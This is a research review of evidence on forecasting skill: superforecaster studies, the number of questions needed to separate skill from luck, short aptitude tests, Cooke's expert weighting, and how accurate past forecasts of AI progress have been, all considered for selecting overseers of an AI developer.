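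A group selected for unusually good results should fall back towards the average next time, because some of its members were lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters avoided this decline two years in a row. But by then the project had moved them into elite teams, which may have made them better.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues offer a cleaner test, because they left out the elite teams. After 25 questions had closed, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and followed both groups over the remaining 174 questions. People had answered about 15 of the first 25 on average. The top group stayed ahead for the whole two years, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Scores were adjusted for the difficulty of each question, so nobody could gain by choosing easy ones. People who did well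 on one region or type of question also tended to do well on the others.

Working conditions could explain some of this gap, since people the project put in a team in the first year stayed in one for the second. But teamwork and training together accounted for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) shows a lasting gap between the top and bottom 500 forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public website. But it seems to have chosen the two groups using scores from the same years in which it measured the gap, which would guarantee some gap. By contrast, *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* found almost no correlation between English public health practitioners' results in two successive contests, though only nine people took part in both.

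### Elite teams and effort

Horowitz and colleagues measured how much the elite teams themselves contributed by comparing people who had narrowly qualified for an invitation with people who had narrowly missed one. The two groups had been almost equally accurate in the first year, so who got in was nearly random. In the second year, the invited group did better by 0.265 standard deviations, about half the gap between the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters.

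An effect of this size could explain why superforecasters didn't fall back. On the same kind of measure, forecasters' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.29. If these scores followed a bell curve, the top 2% would have started about 0.70 ahead of the average. With a correlation of 0.65, they should then have lost about 0.25 of that lead the next year, which is close to what the elite teams added. On these rough figures, superforecasters left to work as before would have kept a lead of about 0.45. That is still large, and it is the part of their success they could be expected to take with them to a new job.

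Effort is another possible explanation. In the forum debate *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, one superforecaster argues that the best performers simply checked the news more often and revised their forecasts, while weaker ones let theirs go out of date. The scoring rewarded timely revisions. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, a forecaster who gives 60% to an event that happens after 30 days scores 0.32 if they never revise the forecast. Raising it to 85% halfway through improves the score to 0.18.

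Mellers, Stone and colleagues checked this by scoring only the first forecast each person made on a question. Frequent updating then no longer predicted accuracy, as one would expect, but intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork still did. So diligence explains only part of the difference between forecasters. For a board choosing a director, lasting diligence would be nearly as valuable as talent, if the person brought it to the job. But someone who follows the news every day to climb a leaderboard may not read a long safety report with the same care.

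The forum debate also makes clear that forecasting accuracy varies continuously, with no jump at the top 2%. "Superforecaster" is a label for the high end of that range, much as "NBA player" is in basketball. A rule that admitted only superforecasters would therefore exclude people who were almost exactly as good.

### What predicts accuracy

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed over 40 ways to identify good forecasters and sorted them into five groups, roughly from strongest to weakest: past accuracy; closeness to the crowd forecast; behaviour, such as frequent updating; intelligence and thinking style; and expertise. Expertise includes scores on knowledge tests and CV items such as degrees, publications and media appearances.

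The table shows how strong some of these links were in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project. A value of 0 means no relationship with accuracy, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Pattern-reasoning test | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.22 |
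| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 |

A board can test intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness before it appoints anyone, but together these accounted for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy. Updating and time spent accounted for about 29%, and a board can observe those only after the person starts forecasting. Both percentages are somewhat too high because the researchers fitted them to the same data.

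Intelligence and knowledge probably matter more in the general population than the table suggests. The volunteers were already well educated, and on one short reasoning test they scored about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Differences among them can't show how much better the whole group forecasts than everyone else. The same would be true of candidates for an AI developer's board. The correlation between scores on the pattern-reasoning test and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, which suggests that practice made up for some of the difference in intelligence.

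The link between frequent updating and accuracy may not be causal. Forecasters may revise often because they are curious and follow the news. A board that paid directors to revise their forecasts would get more revisions, but not necessarily better ones.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, although the analysts could read classified material. Slate Star Codex repeats the claim but specifies "CIA analysts". The claim can be traced to a November 2013 *Washington Post* column in which David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to secret intercepts.

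The study that people usually cite for the claim made a different comparison, between analysts' forecasts and the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts, which used ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager responsible for the tournament, and colleagues used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and found that the formula was 34.7% more accurate. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd forecast. Ignatius can't have relied on the full results, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when the column appeared.

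Much of the advantage seems to have come from the formula, which gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review of this and similar studies by the research consultancy Arb, found that the project's own forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they used a prediction market, and that a plain average of their forecasts did notably worse. The project gave superforecasters their own market the following year, and it was about as accurate as the formula. Nobody has published a direct comparison between superforecasters and the analysts.

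The analysts may not have been domain experts on these questions either. One commenter on Arb's review points out that intelligence analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

We also don't know whether the analysts' market was better than the agencies' ordinary written reports. One study had five analysts read such reports and estimate the probabilities they implied, and concluded that the market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is...*, objected that readers who were better forecasters themselves also extracted much better forecasts from the reports (a correlation of 0.98). The study may therefore have measured the readers' forecasting skill more than the quality of the reports.

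Arb found surprisingly few fair comparisons between forecasters and domain experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that practised amateurs on Metaculus also appear to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several questions about the pandemic.

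This evidence gives an AI developer little reason to replace its machine learning specialists with general forecasters. Arb suggests recruiting specialists who are keen to forecast, because it thinks, without much confidence, that expertise may matter more in machine learning than in politics. The commenter on its review sees forecasting platforms mainly as a way to identify real experts more reliably than a PhD does. Platforms can do this even if generalists don't beat specialists, as long as specialists differ in accuracy, and Tetlock's comparison of foxes and hedgehogs suggests they do.

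### Limits of the tournament evidence

Nearly all of these results come from questions about geopolitics and economics. Skill carried over from one region or type of question to another, which is encouraging, but every question was the kind that intelligence agencies care about. Superforecasters have often underestimated progress in AI.

Most of the questions also resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so their skill lets them see further ahead, but only by months. In Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Tetlock sees no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years out, beyond the very obvious. According to a superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed,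 the organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. If so, the tournament is weak evidence of how well people judge rare disasters, the events that most worry AI overseers.

The forecasters were volunteers, and those who persevered were unusual. When IARPA ran another tournament in 2018, 1,939 people joined one research team and completed its entry tests, but only 559 went on to forecast actively. Directors required to forecast might put in much less effort. The successful teams also differed from boards, where everyone knows who the chief executive is. The teams had no appointed leaders, most members used pseudonyms, and status depended on accuracy.

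Volunteers also had little to lose from a mistake, and the Brier score penalised a false alarm as heavily as a missed warning of the same size. Mellers, Stone and colleagues describe how analysts recently blamed for missing a threat become quicker to raise the alarm, while those blamed for a false alarm become slower. A director could well react the same way after a public scandal, whatever their forecasting record as a volunteer.

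Finally, the forecasters could not influence the events they predicted, such as whether North Korea tested a weapon or Moody's downgraded Greece. But a director who sees a 10% chance of a serious incident can vote to delay the release, and that vote may make the forecast wrong.

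## How many predictions does it take to tell skill from luck, and can a short test replace them?

The Good Judgment Project chose 100 forecasters based on about 15 questions each, and as a group they stayed ahead for two years. This was possible because luck largely averages out over a group. A board filling one seat has to judge individuals, and 15 questions are far too few for that.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%. One forecaster says 50% and another says 70%. The first gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The second gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.29. So the second forecaster does 0.04 worse on average, but does either 0.16 better or 0.24 worse on any single question, depending on luck.

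More generally, let p be the true probability and o the outcome (1 or 0). The second forecaster is off by d in either direction. The gap between the two Brier scores on one question is

(p ± d − o)² − (p − o)² = d² ± 2d(p − o)

The last term averages zero, because o equals p on average, so the expected gap is d². The same term has a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)), which equals d when p is 50%. Over N independent questions, luck therefore moves the average gap by about d/√N, its standard error. The expected gap reaches two standard errors when

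d² = 2d/√N, or N = 4/d²

With that many questions, the better forecaster will score better about 98% of the time. But the observed gap will be smaller than two standard errors about half the time, so a board that required a gap that large would often reach no verdict. To have an 80% chance of seeing one, the board needs about twice as many questions.

| Second forecaster's error (d) | Expected Brier gap | Questions for an expected gap of two standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of seeing such a gap |
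|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

These figures assume that both people answer the same questions at the same time and that one of them is exactly right. All real forecasters make errors. If one is typically off by 0.1 and the other by 0.2, in unrelated directions, it takes about 220 questions instead of 100 to get an expected gap of two standard errors.

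The figures also assume true probabilities near 50%. For other probabilities the formula is N = 16p(1 − p)/d². Unlikely events produce less noise, but forecasters' errors on them tend to be smaller in absolute terms. Suppose the true chance of a serious accident is 1% per release, and one adviser says 1% while another says 3%. Telling them apart would take about 400 releases, about four of which would end in accidents.

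### Is 100 questions enough?

Atanasov and Himmelstein advise tournament organisers who have the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. The formula supports using 100 questions to distinguish forecasters who differ a lot, such as one with an error of 20 percentage points and one with none, but not to choose between two good candidates.

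Comparing many people at once makes luck a bigger problem. If twenty equally skilled candidates apply for a post, there is a 37% chance that at least one will score two standard errors better than their skill warrants. A tournament can tolerate a few lucky forecasters among its top 2% because it averages their forecasts with everyone else's, but a board that appoints the top scorer relies on one person's judgment.

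Even comparisons between whole teams can be inconclusive. Metaculus runs regular contests between its professional forecasters and AI forecasting systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question on the site's scale. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead of 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 was statistically significant, but their lead of 8.9 points in the fourth quarter was not.

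### When one judgment decides many questions

The formula treats questions as independent, but questions about AI are often linked. In a year of fast progress, test scores, developers' revenue and the length of tasks that AI can finish all tend to beat expectations. Someone who expected fast progress will look good on all these questions because of one correct judgment.

If the gap between two forecasters' scores has a correlation of r between any two questions, N questions carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With 60 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 9 independent questions. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right would then beat one whose probabilities are off by 20 points about 72% of the time, compared with 94% if all 60 questions were independent.

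Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of them gives only as much information as 10 independent questions. At 0.01, the limit is 100, which is exactly the number the formula gives for an error of 20 points.

Linked outcomes make the score gaps correlated only when one forecaster's answers also lean consistently in one direction compared with the other's. If a forecaster is too high on some questions and too low on others, the effects of a fast year mostly cancel out. But people who disagree about AI usually lean one way, because some expect rapid progress nearly everywhere and others expect delays nearly everywhere.

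Spreading the questions over several years makes their results less correlated. Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions a year for six years, and the score gaps correlate at 0.1 within a year but not between years. The 60 questions are then worth about 32 independent ones. That figure is probably too high, since a period of fast progress can last longer than a year. Including questions about which developer will lead, or whether a bill will pass, also helps because they depend less on the overall pace of AI progress.

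The forecaster competing with the researcher for a board seat had answered 200 questions over four years. If these were all independent, they would be enough to tell a perfect forecaster from a rival whose probabilities were off by about 14 percentage points. With the same correlation of 0.1 within each year, they are worth about 34 independent questions, which are enough to detect only errors of about 34 points or more. The good record might mostly show that the forecaster was right about the speed of AI progress in those four years. A board would want to know that, but it shouldn't count it as 200 separate successes.

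### Learning more from each answer

A yes-or-no question reveals little about how close a forecaster came. Someone who expected an AI system to score 74% on a test and someone who expected 20% might both say that it probably won't reach 75%. Asking them to predict the score itself shows the difference between them. In the quantile format, the forecaster gives five figures, chosen so that the outcome has a 5% chance of being no higher than the first, in their view, and a 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance for the others. The penalty for each figure grows with its distance from the outcome, and is larger when the outcome falls on the side of the figure that the forecaster thought less likely.

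Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, tested quantile forecasts on 1,147 people recruited online. They also asked for probability forecasts of the same quantities, with the possible outcomes divided into five ranges. With quantile forecasts, accuracy on one set of questions explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on another set, compared with 17% for probability forecasts. Scores on sets of six questions were also more consistent with quantile forecasts. However, participants found the quantile format harder to understand, and some gave figures in an impossible order, such as a 25th percentile higher than their 50th.

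A board could therefore learn about a candidate faster by asking for numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no answers. The outcomes would still be linked, since a year of fast AI progress can push twenty test scores above the candidate's estimates just as easily as it can turn twenty answers from no to yes.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute built a test that takes about an hour and combines short reasoning tasks with real forecast questions. They describe it in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper first posted in November 2024 and revised several times since.

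Anyone can see how the tasks work in *fpt-battery*, a public software package from the Forecasting Research Institute. In one task, candidates have five seconds to choose between two lotteries, such as one with 1 gold coin among 10 coins and another with 36 among 400. The first gives better odds of drawing gold (10% against 9%), but people who look only at the number of gold coins pick the second, a mistake psychologists call denominator neglect.

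Another task uses two urns, one with 70 blue balls and 30 red, and the other with 30 blue and 70 red. Candidates see balls drawn from one urn and judge which urn it is. After one blue ball, there is a 70% chance that it is the mostly blue urn, and after two the chance is 84%. The task tests Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives. In other tasks, candidates continue number series, complete visual patterns, read graphs, and solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer.

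In versions 7 and 8 of the paper, the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. In an earlier version, the figure was a little over 60% for the whole test and roughly 40% for the reasoning tasks alone. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from the same project, which recruited 170 people on Facebook for a pilot and then 1,194 for a larger study. Participants in the larger study forecast 36 quantities. Their scores on the reasoning tasks correlated at 0.67 with their accuracy, explaining about 45% of the variance.

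The higher figure depends on including real forecasts, which nobody can score straight away. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, reports that participants answered surveys in seven weekly rounds, the last a month before the questions resolved, so first-round forecasts took about ten weeks to score. The candidate finishes in an hour, but the board has to wait weeks for a full result or rely on the reasoning tasks alone. The board could also compare the forecasts with other people's, which *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* found can be a less noisy measure of skill than comparing them with the outcomes.

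A short selection of the reasoning tasks correlates with forecasting accuracy nearly as strongly as the full set does. The full set took the pilot group about 103 minutes and had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy. A 17-minute selection had a correlation of 0.61, and adding two more tasks, for a total of 38 minutes, raised this to 0.67. The lottery task alone had a correlation above 0.5. But the tasks overlap a good deal in what they measure. Helmer (2026), in *Bayesian Update*, found that the easier version of the urn task had a correlation of 0.44 with accuracy, but only 0.29 with the part of accuracy that the five best lottery items did not explain.

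A traditional calibration score, based on general knowledge questions, was one of the least useful measures. Merkle and colleagues found that it added little information about the ability that the tasks measure in common, at any level of that ability, and they suggest dropping it. They concede that their model reduces ability to a single number, so a task that looks uninformative may still capture a separate aspect of forecasting. Even so, the result is evidence against using a trivia-based calibration test as a quick substitute for a track record.

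The test would probably work less well on candidates for a board than on people recruited through Facebook. Merkle and colleagues found that the tasks give more information about weaker forecasters than about stronger ones. The candidates, like the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, are also likely to be more alike in reasoning ability than the general public. If their task scores varied half as much, and the relationship with accuracy otherwise stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.67 to about 0.41, and the tasks would explain about 17% of the variance in accuracy instead of 45%.

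The questions used to check the test also limit what it can show. They covered finance, politics, energy and technology, but all asked for the future value of something people already track, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate, and they resolved within about ten weeks. Someone who extrapolates recent data sensibly will do well on such questions, but there may be no such data for predicting a new kind of accident.

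### What a pass shows about one candidate

According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, two-thirds of previously identified superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. But if superforecasters are rare, most people who score that high are not superforecasters. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 20 of them (2%) are superforecasters. About 13 of the 20 will be among the 250 people above the 75th percentile, so only about 5% of that group are superforecasters. A lower score is also informative, since only about 7 of the other 750 people (0.9%) are superforecasters. But a board that used the 75th percentile as its pass mark would reject a third of the superforecasters who applied.

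The paper also reports that the top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. This is compatible with the 5% figure because the two use different definitions of a superforecaster. In the 5% calculation, superforecasters are 2% of the population. If the term instead covers anyone who does as well as a typical superforecaster on these particular questions, many more people may qualify. If everyone in the top 20% did, 80% of those above the 75th percentile would count as superforecasters. That is an upper limit, because a group can match superforecasters on average while many of its members fall short.

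The second definition is probably more useful for a board, which needs someone who forecasts well, with or without a title. But it relies more heavily on the test's short-term questions, which may be too easy to separate very good forecasters from excellent ones. A board could reasonably use the test to screen out people who handle probabilities badly, then look at the remaining candidates' forecasts. Ranking those candidates by their test scores would be much harder to justify.

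### Cooke's method

Risk analysts in technical fields such as nuclear safety have long had to rely on experts when data are scarce. French and colleagues, introducing a book on structured expert judgement, date the first practical studies to the second half of the 1980s. They complain that important decisions still too often rest on one expert's opinion or on several opinions combined poorly. Cooke's method instead weights the experts on a panel by their answers to test questions. In an interview for ISRM's *Structured Expert Judgment*, the statistician Anca Hanea likens this kind of check to calibrating measuring instruments.

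The analysts begin with seed questions, often ten or so, whose answers they know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three figures, which they think the true value has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, over many questions 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.

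The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Suppose one expert's answers to ten seed questions are split 1, 4, 4 and 1 among the four ranges. The usual formula gives this expert a score of about 0.83. A second expert, whose ranges are too narrow, has a split of 3, 2, 2 and 3 and scores about 0.002. The analysts multiply each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so very wide ranges earn little weight. They use the results as weights when they average the experts' answers to the real questions, and may exclude experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. If the two experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first would get over 400 times as much weight as the second.

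Ten questions are therefore enough to expose severe overconfidence, but not to rank good experts. If the first expert had one more miss, for a split of 2, 4, 3 and 1, their calibration score would drop from 0.83 to about 0.31. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing at least three times in ten, so bad luck could cut a good expert's weight by more than half.

The best evidence for the method comes from real risk assessments. Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 of them, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test the results. The weighted panels usually did better than panels that gave every expert equal weight. Robert Clemen had earlier objected that much of the supporting evidence tested panels on the same questions that had set their weights. When he held back questions one at a time, the advantage was no longer clear. Holding back questions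 avoids this circularity, but it still tests the method only on questions whose answers are available. It is harder to establish whether the experts who do best on those are also the best on the real questions, especially if the real questions concern an unprecedented accident.

No published study of AI risk appears to have weighted its experts by Cooke's method. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate how severe various harms would be over five years. To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions, neither of which tests accuracy.

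*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) examines whether experts whose estimates were further from the panel's consensus also reported wider uncertainty. This check can catch a lone expert who is sure of an unusual view, but it also counts against that expert if the rest of the panel is wrong. The study also found some apparent mistakes. One expert, asked how much AI would increase a risk factor, gave a figure three times lower than the starting value, which they had apparently ignored. Another gave the same estimate for easy and hard AI capability tests, although a model that passes a harder test should generally give attackers more help.

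*Scalable Delphi* (2026) comes closer to Cooke's approach, but uses language models to simulate the experts. It checks their estimates of AI-related cyber risk against verifiable quantities. Extending such checks to human experts may be difficult. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed out that formal expert panels are expensive, and that few people understand both AI development and the fields where it could do harm.

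An AI developer already has some of the material for such a test, because its staff hold many unpublished results from tests of its models. A candidate for the board could estimate several of these results before seeing them. The board would have the scores the same day, on questions much closer to a director's work than trivia or exchange rates. It would need to draw the results from different kinds of test, and include some where the model did worse than its predecessors, to avoid mistaking one correct judgment for many.

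## How accurate have predictions about AI been?

Most people who made numerical forecasts of AI progress underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have erred in both directions, and it is unclear whether AI experts or good general forecasters predict AI better. The evidence is limited, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

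### Specialists against superforecasters

The fullest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or domain experts, meaning people chosen for their knowledge of a subject such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. Participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). They had four months to change each other's minds, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

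The experts weren't typical of their professions. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about how well AI would do on particular tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

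| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both did badly. Treating each figure as a forecast on a yes-or-no question gives the experts an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

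The experts' apparently large lead may reflect a single better judgment, because all four results depended on how fast AI improved in the same three years. Some of the lead may also have come from people's usual optimism about the technology they work on, rather than from knowing more about AI. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

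Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that luck could easily produce. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's third percentile.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend line. A board that checks a candidate's record on AI should therefore compare it with a trend line as well as with other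 people's forecasts, or it may pay for judgment that is no better than extending the trend.

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligent machines, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasting one year ahead

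AI Digest's survey for 2025 covered a much shorter period. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

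The table compares their median forecasts with what happened. The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
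| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The worst miss among the tests was on Cybench, where the median forecaster expected the score to rise by 27 percentage points and it rose by 47. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen participants gave and suggested two causes. Some participants judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where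 they expected a rise of 16 points and the score rose by nine. A few forecasts for RE-Bench were above the maximum possible score of about 1.8.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the companies' combined revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year. Many participants also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the December figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times. The same people overestimated how much the public would come to worry about technology.

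Other questions in the survey were closer to an overseer's work. OpenAI rates the danger from its own models in several areas, and participants gave the probability that it would raise each rating during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Many forecasters wrongly doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI also removed a fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so the question about it never resolved. The same could easily happen to an overseer's forecasts if the company they oversee controls the definitions.

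People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. A person can predict rapid gains on tests and still think that human-level AI is decades away, because the tests leave out most of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. They disagree largely about how much the tests mean, so scoring forecasts of one year's test results can't show which of them is right.

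Several well-known forecasters did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports that three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, a respectable result for people whose scenario many readers found extreme. However, these three were the staff who chose to put their names to their forecasts, and the ranking is based on ten resolved questions, half of them about test scores. All three overestimated progress on at least one test. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts were somewhat too high for test scores and far too low for revenue.

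### What earlier exercises found

Machine learning researchers' 2016 forecasts were more accurate than their later reputation suggests. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, they estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do each of various tasks. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked 32 tasks about six and a half years later. The forecasts implied that about nine would be feasible by then, and Levermore found that ten were. The researchers' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.19. It would have been about 0.26 if they had multiplied or divided all their predicted times by 1.5.

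Ten tasks out of 32 is 31%, and someone who knew that figure in advance and gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.21, only slightly worse than the researchers' 0.19. So the researchers were right about the overall pace but were only modestly able to predict which tasks would come first. They did have some ability to do this, because shuffling their dates among the tasks produced a much worse score of 0.31. AI did better than they expected at writing text and code, and worse at games and robotics. Levermore had to judge some outcomes subjectively, and thinks the true count could be anywhere from seven to 15.

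Forecasts made after 2020 predicted much slower progress than occurred. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the superforecasters greatly underestimated progress, as did forecasters in a follow-up for 2023, and that AI experts were even further off. It also reports that in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, machine learning researchers thought AI was years away from being able to write a high-school history essay.

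How accurate forecasters look can depend on which questions they answer, as a Metaculus tournament on AI shows. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned the tournament, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the crowd's forecasts of progress were neither too fast nor too slow, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Its overestimates were often large, with outcomes below a level that it had given a 90% chance of being reached.

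The crowd also did worse on AI than on other subjects, even with prize money available. On Metaculus's scale for questions about quantities, a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament and 2.17 across all such questions on the site. Open Philanthropy doubts that some of the tournament's questions measured AI progress. One set relied on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Others asked about the number of papers in a given half-year, which may depend on when conferences are held.

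Nicholas Carlini's survey in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) will eventually test overconfidence more directly. It has about 30 questions, half asking for a probability and half for a 90% range. Respondents who leave an email address receive an update each January from 2026 to 2030 on how they are doing.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Futures Project and AI Digest closed their survey for 2026 on January 25. Its questions cover the whole year, so nobody can rank the participants yet. Events are already overtaking some other forecasts for 2026, and others have become hard to score because the tests have changed.

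Many of these predictions concern the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mainly in software, and then estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It also publishes a stricter version that requires 80% success, which gives much shorter time horizons.

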